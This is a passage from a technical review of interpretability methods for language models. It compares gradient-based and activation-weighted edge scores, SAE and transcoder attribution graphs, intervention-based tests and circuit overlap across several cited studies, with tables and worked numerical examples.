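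Their main method, feature attribution patching (FAP), adapts attribution patching to features that write to several layers:

score(f, t) = Σ_s Δa_f(t) W_f^(s) · ∇_{h_s(t)} L

Here Δa_f(t) is the difference in feature f's activation between the clean and counterfactual prompts at position t, W_f^(s) is the vector that the feature writes to place s in the model, and the last factor is the gradient of the metric L at that place. If a feature's activation differs by 2 and it writes to three layers, where the dot products of its vectors with the gradients are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, its score is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.8.

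Chen and colleagues' experiment compares node scores. Each of these writes, which they call an edge, connects a feature to a place in the residual stream rather than to another feature, and they add up the writes to score the feature.

The alternatives were a version of RelP for these dictionaries (CLT-RelP), the size of the feature's activation, and the measured effect of replacing one feature at a time. The comparison also included FAP-Synergy, which adjusts the FAP ranking using pairs of features. Each cell in the table gives the divergence with 50 features and then with 200.

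| Method | IOI, Llama | IOI, Gemma | Docstrings, Llama | Docstrings, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59, 1.32 | 1.29, 1.18 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| One at a time | 1.26, 1.22 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.40, 0.39 |
| CLT-RelP | 1.32, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.55 | 0.42, 0.31 |
| FAP | 1.33, 0.85 | 0.91, 0.52 | 0.78, 0.53 | 0.41, 0.30 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.29 |

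The divergence varies a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.7 on IOI with 50 features, but averaging over 2,000 IOI prompts reduces the uncertainty in each mean to about 0.01. The gap between activation size and FAP is far larger than this uncertainty, while the gap between FAP and CLT-RelP with 200 features is too small to matter.

The activation-weighted edge score multiplies activation by weight, so these poor results for activation size alone shouldn't count against attribution graphs. A feature with an activation of 40 and a weight of 0.05 contributes 2, while one with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 4.5. Ranking by activation size puts the first feature far ahead. The experiment confirms that the weight is important, but it doesn't include the influence scores that researchers use to prune attribution graphs.

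With 50 features on IOI in Llama, FAP and CLT-RelP have almost the same divergence, at 1.33 and 1.32, but their faithfulness differs, at 0.27 and 0.15. Divergence depends on the whole distribution over next tokens, while faithfulness here depends only on the difference between two logits, so a circuit can be better at choosing between the two names without being better at predicting the rest of the distribution. With 800 features, the two methods have almost the same faithfulness, at 0.76 and 0.75.

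### Why replacing one feature at a time stops helping

Replacing each feature in turn measures its effect directly and does well with 50 features. On IOI in Gemma, its divergence of 0.81 is the lowest of any method at that size. With 800 features, however, its divergence is still 0.64, while that of FAP, an approximation, is 0.15.

Chen and colleagues found that most replacements had no effect on the output. On an average prompt, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a nonzero effect. After selecting these, the method has no basis for ranking the rest, so its choices are effectively random. Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundancy among the features and to other features compensating for the missing one. Redundancy would usually make an effect very small rather than exactly zero, so limited numerical precision may also contribute.

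A gradient can do better here. For example, suppose the output equals the larger of two features' contributions, which are 2.0 and 1.9. Removing the first feature lowers the output by only 0.1, because the second takes over. But the output's slope with respect to the first contribution is 1, so activation times gradient gives the first feature a score of 2.0. This score overestimates the effect of removing only that feature by a factor of 20.

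But the final test removes every feature outside the circuit at once. Removing both of these features lowers the output by 2.0, so the gradient's "error" is a better guide to what the circuit needs. The gradient won't always be a good guide, though. In the earlier example with a flat ceiling, two redundant features both had zero gradients, so a gradient method would have dropped them both.

FAP also takes much less compute. It uses one forward and one backward pass per prompt, while replacing features one at a time takes more than 4,000 forward passes.

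### What pairs of features add

Neither method considers whether two features matter more together than apart. FAP-Synergy tries to correct this for features near the cutoff. For a borderline feature b and a feature c that is already safely in the circuit, it computes

synergy(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c})

where M is how much of the metric those features restore. If each restores 0.1 by itself and the pair restores 0.5, their synergy is 0.3. If each restores 0.4 and the pair also restores 0.4, the features are redundant and their synergy is −0.4.

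Chen and colleagues sample eight partners for each borderline feature, take the median synergy, and divide it by the partners' median individual effect. They add three times this ratio to the feature's normalised FAP score, but only if the ratio is positive. A feature that is redundant with its partners therefore keeps its original score instead of being penalised.

The correction helps mainly when the budget is very small. With 50 features on IOI, it lowers the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. Plain FAP needs 75 features to do as well. With 100 features, the gain is only about 0.01, and with 200 there is no gain on IOI. Using 25 fewer features would matter to someone paying a language model to describe each one, but computing the synergies takes extra runs of the model being studied.

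One of the rescued features in Llama, which fell just below the cutoff under FAP, responds to tokens that start with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". Its synergy with a later feature for given names is about 0.16, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the initial letter increases the model's confidence that the token is a name. Its synergy with a feature for "Jacob" is about −0.38, which suggests that the two features carry much of the same information.

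Synergy between the J feature and the given-name feature doesn't justify drawing an edge from the first to the second, because synergy is symmetrical and measures only the final output. Two features could have high synergy because one feeds the other, or because both feed a third feature that requires input from each. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to patch the edge itself.

A small budget can also remove a useful feature with little effect on the overall score. On a prompt that starts "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", one Gemma or Llama feature is active on the "and" between the two names. Both FAP methods keep this feature with a budget of 100 but drop it with a budget of 50, so the smaller circuit no longer shows how the model represents the pair of names.

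### One GPT-2 prompt, two graphs

Two forum posts come closer to comparing edges between dictionary features. Both study GPT-2 small and they share a prompt, but one uses ablation and the other uses gradients.

To build the ablation graph in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, Udell (2024) placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Udell set each feature to zero in turn, recorded how the features in the next layer changed, and kept the largest changes as edges. On the prompt "Copyright (C", where the model gives a closing bracket 82% probability as the next token, this produced four separate chains of features. One chain concerned being inside brackets, two concerned words starting with C, and one concerned acronyms. Udell calls such chains causal threads because each carries much the same meaning from layer to layer.

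To check these interpretations, Udell ablated each thread on a new prompt that should depend on it. As a control, Udell ablated an arbitrary feature at each of the same layers. The table shows how many percentage points the top token's probability fell.

| Thread | New prompt | Top token | Original probability | Loss from ablating the thread | Loss from the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | A sentence about brackets in Lisp | ) | 42.2% | 42.2 | 3.0 |
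| C-words, first thread | "According to a new report from C" | NET | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| C-words, second thread | The same | NET | 14.9% | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | DI | 99.9% | 80.7 | 1.5 |

The results for brackets and acronyms are convincing. For C-words, the control damaged the top token as much as the thread did. The tokens that replaced "NET" give some evidence for the first C-word thread. Ablating that thread raised the probability of a full stop by 29 points, as if the model no longer predicted a longer word beginning with the C, whereas the control mostly raised other endings, such as "red". Ablating the second thread also raised other endings, so little distinguishes it from the control.

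Udell also kept only the features in the graphs and ablated all the others. This ruined the model's output, so those features are not enough to produce the behaviour. In another check, Udell scaled one feature by different amounts and found that a feature in the next layer responded almost linearly, apart from one sudden jump. A gradient should work well for that edge on either side of the jump, but this check covered only one pair of features.

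*(Not) Explaining GPT-2-Small Forward Passes with Edge-Level Autoencoder Circuits* (Udell, 2025) built its gradient graph by reimplementing the method of Marks and colleagues for single prompts, with the loss as the metric. On "Copyright (C", with the same residual-stream SAEs, this method also found a C-word thread and ranked it highest.

The agreement is encouraging because the ablation graph doesn't depend on a linear approximation. But it covers only one thread on one prompt, and the ablation evidence was weakest for the C-word threads. The ablation graph also ranks edges by how much they change the next feature, while the gradient graph ranks them by their effect on the loss. If the graphs had disagreed, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was an inaccurate gradient or the different targets.

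### Do the top nodes explain the output?

Udell then added SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs and examined the gradient graphs for five prompts. For each prompt, the next table shows the highest-scoring feature just before the output, described by the tokens it promotes.

| Prompt | Model's top token | Tokens promoted by the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) (82%) | Closing brackets, forms of "be" |
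| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan (81%) | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | Again (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question (6%) | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello (9%) | Code |

Udell counts only the first and fourth as matches. This seems a little strict, since a feature for the surnames of people called Michael explains a good part of why the model predicts "Jordan". The last prompt is a clear failure.

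Udell argues that if the final nodes of a circuit don't explain the output, nothing earlier in the graph can make up for it. Even in the two successful cases, the strongest incoming edges didn't help. For each target, Udell looked at the strongest source in each of three preceding sublayers. Two of the three had no clear meaning, and the third was a feature for casual exclamations.

This is a fair complaint about these graphs, but the argument relies heavily on one node. A logit is a sum of contributions from many features, and several moderate ones can together explain a token that the largest doesn't. It would be more informative to know how much of the logit the top ten or twenty features account for, and whether those features make sense.

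The incoming edges also suggest a problem that has little to do with gradients. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were strong sources for both the bracket feature and the question feature, although the prompts have almost nothing in common. We would expect this if the two source features are active on most prompts. A counterfactual prompt would have removed much of their contribution. Marks and colleagues used counterfactual pairs for their agreement circuits, which may be one reason those circuits were easier to interpret.

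Udell concludes instead that circuits built from ordinary SAEs don't explain enough and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary. The evidence is that Ameisen and colleagues used them to obtain a readable account of how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers. But their work also used a different score, a far larger model and a much more regular task, so we can't tell from it whether the dictionary made the difference. A better test would be to run both kinds of dictionary on these five GPT-2 prompts with the same baseline.

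## How well does each score predict the effect of an intervention?

The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates nodes, so a faithful circuit can contain many wrong edges. A more direct way to test edge scores is to intervene on an edge's source and measure how much the target or the output changes. Researchers repeat this for many edges and check how well the scores match the measured changes.

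### What counts as agreement

Researchers mostly use three measures of how well a score predicts the effects of interventions. Spearman correlation compares the ranking of edges by score with their ranking by effect. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between scores and effects is to linear. Top-edge agreement counts how many of the edges with the largest effects also have the highest scores.

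These measures can lead to opposite conclusions when most edges have very little effect. For example, a graph might have 1,000 edges, ten with effects of about 10 and the rest with effects between 0 and 0.1.

| Score | Spearman | Pearson | Top ten found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the ten large edges, random order for the rest | 0.03 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Zero for the ten large edges, exactly right for the rest | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0 |

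The first score is useful for finding a circuit and the second is not, even though the second has a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Spearman correlation gives every edge the same weight, so the 990 negligible edges determine the result, while Pearson correlation depends almost entirely on the ten large edges.

### Matching the score to the intervention

An edge or a feature has a different effect for each intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define a first-order effect as the average over prompts of

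Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where H is the model's activations, F is the output and Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes. The gradient alone isn't a prediction until someone has chosen Δ.

Guo and colleagues scored SAE features rather than edges, using four pairs of language models and SAEs. When setting a single feature to zero changed the output, the gradient had predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which they fitted to the relationship between a feature's activation and the output across prompts, was correct in only 17–35%. The probe could score below 50% partly because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

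For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a method ranked features by their statistical relationship to the output. Removing its top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of *Turkish*, but removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. One backward pass closely predicted both results. This example was picked after the main analysis, to illustrate the difference.

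For edges, the clearest evidence on matching comes from a model of a fly's visual system. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied flyvis, a recurrent network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's. Each of its 604 connections joins one type of cell to another, with a single strength for all the synapses between them. That is few enough to intervene on every connection, so the experiment can reveal edges that a score misses. Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the network and measured the effect on each version's motion output. The stimuli were a moving grating and a grating whose contrast flips at each step, which reverses the direction of motion in the network's output.

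The interventions replaced a connection's current with zero, its average from other movies, or its current from the other stimulus. The averages came from movies of gratings moving in other directions, because an average from the same movie would put information about that movie back into the network.

For a connection with strength w and replacement current r, the first-order score that matches the intervention is

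w · ∇_w M − ∇_x M · r

where M is the reported motion and x is the input to the receiving cells. The zero-baseline score leaves out the second term. As with s1 in the earlier two-source example, a connection that carries almost the same current on average as on this movie can then score highly, although the replacement barely changes M.

The table shows how well the scores predicted the measured effects. "First-order" is edge attribution patching, and IG is integrated gradients.

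| Score and its baseline | Intervention | Spearman, moving grating | Spearman, reversed motion | Share of true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.50 |
| First-order, zero | Mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.49 |
| First-order, mean | Mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.66 |
| First-order, zero | Other stimulus | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.48 |
| First-order, other stimulus | Other stimulus | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.57 |
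| IG, zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.47 |
| IG, mean | Mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.51 |

For mean replacement, the matched first-order score has an average Spearman correlation of 0.872, compared with 0.126 for the zero-baseline score. The zero-baseline score predicts the effect of setting a connection to zero very well, but it fails here because mean replacement sets the connection to its mean instead.

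The mismatch reduces accuracy less at the top of the ranking. With the wrong baseline, the score still finds about 10 of the 20 most important connections, compared with about 13 with the right one. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen top-20 connection outranks a randomly chosen connection from the rest. It is 0.933 with the wrong baseline and 0.970 with the right one. Even at 0.933, about 39 of the 584 other connections outrank each top-20 connection on average.

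IG does worse than the simpler score even when its baseline matches. Its path changes all 604 connections together, while the experiment changes one at a time. The effects can differ when connections interact, as in the earlier example where two sources shared a ceiling. This result is a reason not to use a joint path to predict single interventions, but it doesn't show that averaging gradients along a separate path for each connection would fail.

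Predicting single interventions is also a different task from finding a circuit. Dhawan ranked the connections by their measured effects, kept the top ones and set the rest to zero. A typical version of the network needed 320 of its 604 connections to reproduce the original behaviour on most test movies. A score that predicted every single intervention perfectly would have done no better, because it would have ranked the connections in the same order.

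### From fly connections to language-model features

The lesson about baselines follows from arithmetic, so it should apply to language models too. Activation-weighted graphs use a baseline of zero, so they should be judged by setting features to zero. They may be poor at predicting the effect of patching in activations from a similar prompt.

But the gap will probably be smaller for sparse features. A feature with an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens has a mean of 0.1, so replacing it with its mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. A counterfactual prompt on which the feature is inactive also gives a baseline of zero. The gap matters mainly for features that are active on both prompts, such as a general noun feature in a comparison of singular and plural subjects.

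The high correlations for first-order scores in the fly network may not carry over to language models. The fly network has no attention heads and only 734 free parameters, not counting the decoder that reads out the motion. Its connections are also parts of the model itself, so there are no dictionary errors to make the predictions worse. In language models, ordinary gradients sometimes predict the effects of patching very badly. In the RelP comparison, for example, the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs was 0.01.

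### When an intervention changes which features are active

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, directly tested gradients between SAE features. The main experiment used TopK SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. At each token, these SAEs keep the 16 features with the highest pre-activations, out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. Li removed one feature from the earlier layer and used gradients through the original model to predict the change in every feature of the next layer.

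The error measure is the size of the prediction's error divided by the size of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. The ordinary prediction had a median error of 0.739, only moderately better than predicting no change.

Most of this error comes from assuming that the same features stay active. Suppose the lowest active feature in a TopK SAE has a pre-activation of 2.0 and an inactive feature has 1.9. If the intervention raises only the inactive feature, by 0.2, that feature replaces the active one. Its activation jumps from 0 to 2.1, but the ordinary graph predicts no change because the feature was off before the intervention. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of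 73–84% of the squared change.

Li's *margin graph* uses the same gradients but adds the predicted changes to all the pre-activations, including those of inactive features, and then picks the top 16 again. This lowers the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. The gradients were therefore mostly accurate, and most of the error came from converting them into activations. Letting features switch on and off at the old cutoff isn't enough, because features compete for a fixed number of places. Averaged over removal and two milder interventions, the error was 0.516 with the old cutoff and 0.033 when the top 16 were picked again.

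The problem is much smaller for an SAE with ordinary ReLUs, whose feature activations rise continuously from zero. In that SAE, features that crossed zero made up only 5% of the squared change. The JumpReLU features in many attribution graphs do jump when they cross their thresholds, but one feature turning on doesn't force another off, so the error could be anywhere between these two cases.

Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference between singular and plural verbs. The margin graph predicted the change in this preference less accurately than the ordinary graph, even though it predicted the features better. This happened because a small shift in the model's activations can swap one feature for another, and the features that enter and leave add up to a larger change than the shift itself. The edge score that best predicts features may therefore not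 be the best choice for predicting behaviour.

### Influence and ablation in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested their activation-weighted graphs on 20 prompts. They removed every feature in turn and used KL divergence to measure the change in the output distribution. They compared three predictors of this effect: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its total influence on the output through all paths. They correlated the logarithms of these quantities, so a tenfold error counts the same for a weak feature as for a strong one.

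Total influence predicted the effects best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. Influence is calculated from the edges, so its success is some evidence for the edge scores. This result also shows that a feature's direct edge to the output leaves out much of what the feature does.

They also tested pairs of features by removing a source feature and measuring the change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores averaged 0.72. In the three examples they plot, few pairs had high influence and no effect, and few had low influence and a large effect. The scarcity of low-influence pairs with large effects is the more valuable finding because it suggests that the graph misses few strong connections between its own features.

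However, influence has no sign, so they compared it with the absolute size of each change. If the graph showed one feature exciting another that it actually suppresses, the test would still count this as a success. They also froze attention patterns, so the 0.72 doesn't reflect errors from ignoring changes in attention.

The direct edges also had an advantage because of how researchers tested the graph. They used *constrained patching*, which changes what a source writes to the MLP outputs over a range of layers and then holds those outputs fixed. A target that reads from the end of this range receives the source's contribution through the same fixed vectors that define the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges. They consider the real test to be the indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A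 also lowers C when A excites B and B excites C.

The "36+59=" example with Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good test of how well the graph predicts an intervention's effect. Reversing the features for the final digit 6 suppressed the "6 plus 9" features, and with them the features for sums that end in 5. The features that track the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. The model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for the final digit 9 produced 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would have given. The graph correctly predicted which features would respond, but it didn't provide a reliable way to work out the new answer.

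Interventions often have smaller effects than the graph suggests. To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. In the acronym prompt, reversing the one feature for "say a word with A in second place" had only a minor effect, and the effect became clear only when they multiplied the feature by −5. They suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. A Spearman correlation wouldn't reveal this problem because it uses only the rank order of the effects.

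### Errors grow with depth

A stricter test is whether the replacement model as a whole responds to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both versions of their 18-layer model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in later layers. In this test, they let inactive features become active.

One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the error here could be almost entirely in direction rather than length. The similarity varied with the layer and the kind of perturbation, mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

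The disagreement grows over later layers. The predicted direction gets worse gradually, but the predicted size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, which doesn't account for changes in the residual vector's length. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results to the cross-layer transcoder, though their errors grew slightly faster.

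These results seem less encouraging than the correlation of 0.72, but the tests differ. The correlation only requires the graph to rank effects roughly correctly, and constrained patching prevents some errors from building up. The graph is more trustworthy for predicting which features an ablation will affect than for predicting by how much, particularly many layers later.

### Testing only the strongest edges

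Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, ran a much larger test. Their SAEs learn features of the average activation over a whole turn in a conversation, so a graph needs only one node for each feature in each turn. They built graphs for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with features at four layers. Their score for an edge from A to B is

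W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) Σ_t α_{A,t} (d_A · g_t)

where |T_A| is the number of tokens in the source's turn, α_{A,t} is the source's activation at token t, d_A is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the target's average pre-activation. This is an activation times a gradient, as in an attribution graph, but the features are several layers apart, so the gradient has to cross MLPs.

To test an edge, Der and colleagues added one unit of the source's direction at every token in the source's turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. They tested the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph, across 300 conversations and three kinds of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The score almost always had the same sign as the effect, and the signs matched in at least 95% of cases in every graph.

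The scores also correlated substantially with the size of the effects. The Spearman correlation was highest for ordinary per-token features and lower for turn-averaged features. Correlations fell as conversations grew from two turns to six, which Der and colleagues attribute to higher-order effects that a first-order score leaves out.

Part of the shortfall may come from the test. The activation-weighted score includes the source's activation, but the intervention adds one unit regardless of that activation. In the two-source example, s1 has the higher activation-weighted score, but adding one unit to s2 would raise the target more than adding one unit to s1. The scores would therefore look wrong even though both weights are exactly right. The gradient alone would be the natural predictor for this intervention, and setting the source to zero would be a fairer test of the activation-weighted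 score.

The test also can't reveal missed edges. If saturation gives an important edge a gradient of zero, it will never be among the top 40, so nobody will measure its effect. These 40 are also a tiny sample, since one 14-turn conversation in the same study produced a graph with 10.4 million edges. The near-perfect agreement on signs shows that the top-scoring edges usually have the correct sign, but not how many edges with equally large effects are ranked too low. Measuring a random sample of low-scoring edges would help to estimate that number.

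### Do transcoders respond to changes as MLPs do?

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on a prompt and still respond differently when the input changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 4.5 + 0.5x for input x, and a transcoder outputs 2x. At x = 3, both output 6, so the transcoder has no reconstruction error. If a single source supplies all of x, the graph attributes all 6 units to that source. Removing the source would lower the transcoder's output to 0, but the MLP's only to 4.5.

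Training doesn't prevent this directly, because it rewards transcoders for matching outputs, not slopes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well the slopes match. An MLP's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes from each of its inputs to each of its outputs. For a transcoder, this matrix is a sum over the active features:

J = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ

where e_f and d_f are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature f. They treated each matrix as one long vector and took the cosine similarity between the two. For a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Even after the best possible rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only about 9% of the squared size of the MLP's.

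No sparse dictionary can score 1, since about 50 active features can't reproduce every slope in a model with 2,560 dimensions. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as there were active transcoder features, those neurons matched the full Jacobian better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2, in the late layers of three Gemma 3 models. The neurons also came close to the best possible result for that number of components.

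Nearly all of the transcoder's agreement came from neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. Agreement was about 0.3 for these features alone and about 0.05 for all the others together. Neuron features make up more than half of the feature activations in late layers but are much rarer in early ones.

Activation-weighted edges are exact only in the replacement model. If the target isn't a neuron feature, the real MLP may respond to the source's contribution differently from how the target's encoder and decoder predict. The next edge in the path then starts from a response that may not occur in the real model, which could help explain why perturbations diverge over several layers.

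However, low alignment doesn't prove that a particular edge is wrong. The cosine gives every input direction equal weight, including directions in which the model's activations rarely vary. It also covers only the MLP, whereas the residual stream carries perturbations forward in both the original and the replacement model. That may be why Ameisen and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they measured only local slopes in this comparison, not the effects of interventions.

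They did intervene in their study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the contributions of the neuron features that matter for arithmetic in one layer lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing the others had no comparably strong effect. But transcoders had readable features for common phrases such as "social security", which single neurons hardly ever represented. A transcoder can therefore make a graph easier to read even though the edges of its features predict the effects of interventions less reliably.

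All these Jacobian measurements used per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that features that wrote more to later layers tended to match their closest neuron less, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not reflect what the original model does. If that holds for larger dictionaries, it would particularly affect the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, because their edge scores add up what a feature writes at several layers.

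## Do different edges mean a different mechanism?

When a gradient-based score and an activation-weighted score return different graphs for the same behaviour, one of the graphs may be wrong. Both could also be correct, because a network can contain several routes to the same output and a small graph can include only some of them.

Two graphs can agree in three ways. They can contain the same edges. They can produce the same behaviour when a researcher ablates everything outside each graph. Or they can support the same explanation once a researcher sorts their features into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", even if the graphs share no features.

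### Two routes to one output

Suppose the input activates two features, a and b, and the output equals whichever is larger. On one sentence, a is 3.0 and b is 2.9. The output's gradient is 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b, so gradient-based scoring keeps only the route through a. On a second sentence, a is 2.9 and b is 3.0, so it keeps only the route through b, and the two circuits have no edges in common.

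Yet either circuit alone produces nearly the full output on either sentence. On the second sentence, the circuit through a gives an output of 2.9 instead of 3.0. If the output is 0 with everything ablated, its faithfulness is 0.97. The completeness measure shows that the two circuits are redundant. Removing the circuit through a on the first sentence lowers the output only to 2.9, so completeness is 0.97, whereas a complete circuit would score 0.

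These may be one mechanism or two, depending on what the features represent. The edges look equally different either way. If a and b both detect a plural subject, the circuits describe the same computation in two places. If a detects a plural ending and b detects the word "many", the model has two ways of solving the task, and each circuit shows one of them.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

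Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

Several studies have judged circuit-finding methods by how much their results overlap with circuits researchers had already found by hand. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues object that overlap counts every node or edge equally, although some matter far more than others. A circuit could share 99 of a reference circuit's 100 edges and still fail if the missing edge connects the input to the first MLP. The reference circuit may also be unreliable.

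Their clearest example compares the circuits for two tasks, naming a capital's country and naming a word's category. The two circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit has only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no rule that predicts faithfulness from overlap alone could get both right. The category circuit is much larger, so it is more likely to contain what another task needs.

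Overlap is still somewhat informative. Across pairs of tasks, it correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But it is easy to predict that circuits with almost nothing in common won't work on each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues found moderate overlap much less informative, and many comparisons between scores fall in that range. Their example compares tasks rather than scores, but the objection to counting all edges equally applies to both.

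### How much one method varies

Before we attribute a difference between graphs to the score, we need to know how much the graph would have changed with the same score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to repeat the target.

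They drew three samples of words from each of four frequency ranges, and three more from a control that mixed the ranges. For each sample, they found a circuit in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect on the output. The edges in these circuits join attention heads and MLPs.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits under three changes. The last column compares same-size circuits found by ACDC and EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blended inputs.

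| Model | New sample, same frequency range | Different frequency range | EAP-IG instead of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.28 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.385 share about 56% of their edges. In the largest model, a new sample of words therefore replaces about 44% of the circuit, and switching to EAP-IG replaces about 56%. Someone who saw only the EAP-IG figure could easily attribute to the method differences that mostly arise without it. These overlaps are still far above chance. Each circuit contains 2.8% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.01.

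Changing the sample hardly affected the circuits' accuracy. A circuit's accuracy on another sample from the same frequency range was within 2% of its accuracy on its original sample. Accuracy on other frequency ranges was at most about three percentage points lower than on the circuit's own range. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, it was 86% on other ranges and 88% on the circuit's own.

Changing the method had a much larger effect. At the same size, the EAP-IG circuits for Pythia-1.4B were only 2% accurate on their own frequency range, and they needed five times as many edges to reach 60%. The two methods' circuits differ in both edges and behaviour, but the EAP-IG circuits look like worse circuits rather than a second mechanism. The gradients may not be the cause, because Bayat Makou and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges without requiring them to connect, whereas the greedy search in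 *Have Faith in Faithfulness* adds only edges that lead into the circuit.

### Which edges change

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation between samples to redundancy. If two edges can serve the same function, ACDC can remove either one, and the other then becomes essential. Small differences in the inputs can determine which edge it removes. In support of this, edges found in only one of the five conditions mostly had EAP-IG scores near or below the cutoff, while edges found in all five ranked well above it.

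In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that every circuit shares recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover almost all of it. The example with features a and b shows why keeping only shared edges fails. The two circuits there have no edges in common, so none would be kept.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges "specific" to one frequency range help on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own. In every model, the reported benefit equals the entire gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, although they say elsewhere that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore appears to have added all the edges outside the shared core, including many that several conditions have in common, which would make the benefit on other ranges less surprising.

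Transfer is also asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words are 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words are only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are somewhat larger, so this resembles the capitals and categories example. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits again had different edges and worked on each other's inputs, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This makes a special mechanism for rare words less likely.

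Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the tests could miss a real difference in mechanism by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorised answer. They used six models in which ablation had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and almost perfect accuracy on each other's samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and their accuracy fell to 58% on the other rule's samples, where random guessing would give 50%. The tests can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, at least in models built to have one.

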